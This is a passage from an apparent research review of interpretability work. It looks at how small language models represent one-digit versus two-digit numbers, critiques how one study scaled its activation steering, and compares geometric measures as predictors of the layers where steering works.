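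Only Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B could name the category when asked to choose between, for instance, "one digit" and "two digits". Gemma switched answers at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The other four may still have the distinction, since their failures may be due more to the multiple-choice format than to the numbers. One was a base model not trained to answer such prompts. Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B mostly chose an option by its position, and Phi also failed when asked which of two numbers was larger.

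The geometric boundary is also less surprising than the term "categorical perception" suggests. The strings "9" and "10" differ in length, and a network that preserves its input will represent that difference whether or not it uses it.

Cacioli tested for a use in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by pushing activations along a probe's direction for one versus two digits. The outcome was the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger, measured as the gap between the two answers' scores, which is normally about 8. (The paper calls this activation patching, but it is steering.)

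| Layer | Change in confidence | Change with random directions | Ratio reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The effect was 34 times smaller at layer 16 than at layer 5 (the text gives about 60), and it remained small at layer 23, where the geometric pattern was near its strongest. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest geometry isn't the one that does the computation.

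The size of the push makes this conclusion doubtful. Cacioli scaled the push to the length of the probe's weight vector, which shrinks as the categories move apart. If a later layer doubled every activation, the weight vector would be about half as long and the gap between the categories twice as wide, so the push would cover only a quarter as much of the gap. Activations tend to get longer with depth, and random pushes also had less effect in later layers. Relative to random pushes, the push along the probe's direction had nearly as much effect at layer 23 as at layer 8. A fair comparison would move the activations by the same fraction of the gap at every layer.

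The direction is also ambiguous. Every two-digit number from 4 to 20 is larger than every one-digit number, so the push may have changed a number's represented size instead of its digit count. The task was about size, so either change could have affected the model's confidence.

### Which measures identify the layers where steering works?

Of these studies, only Bhattarai and Alhanai's compares measures with steering success across layers in several models. Its most relevant results are correlations that control for the data set, which removes differences between behaviors and leaves those between layers and between models.

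| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among difference vectors | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Manifold capacity here is a version of the earlier capacity measure for one pair of categories, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the difference vectors vary in. The signal-to-noise ratio and agreement are the best-supported predictors of where steering changes a model's answers. Intrinsic dimension is a poor predictor because it correlated positively with steerability on truthfulness and safety data sets but negatively on persona data sets. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions and a single steering method.

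The result doesn't apply to probe accuracy. In the earlier 2,880-dimension example, the best probe is 99.9% accurate but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.006, so the two measures could easily peak at different layers. Cacioli's probe was perfect at every primary layer, so its accuracy couldn't show which of those layers mattered. Braun steered at only one layer, and Raju compared whole encoders instead of layers. None of these studies tested whether steering works best at the onset layer, at a peak in raw centroid distance, or where the activations form distinct clusters.
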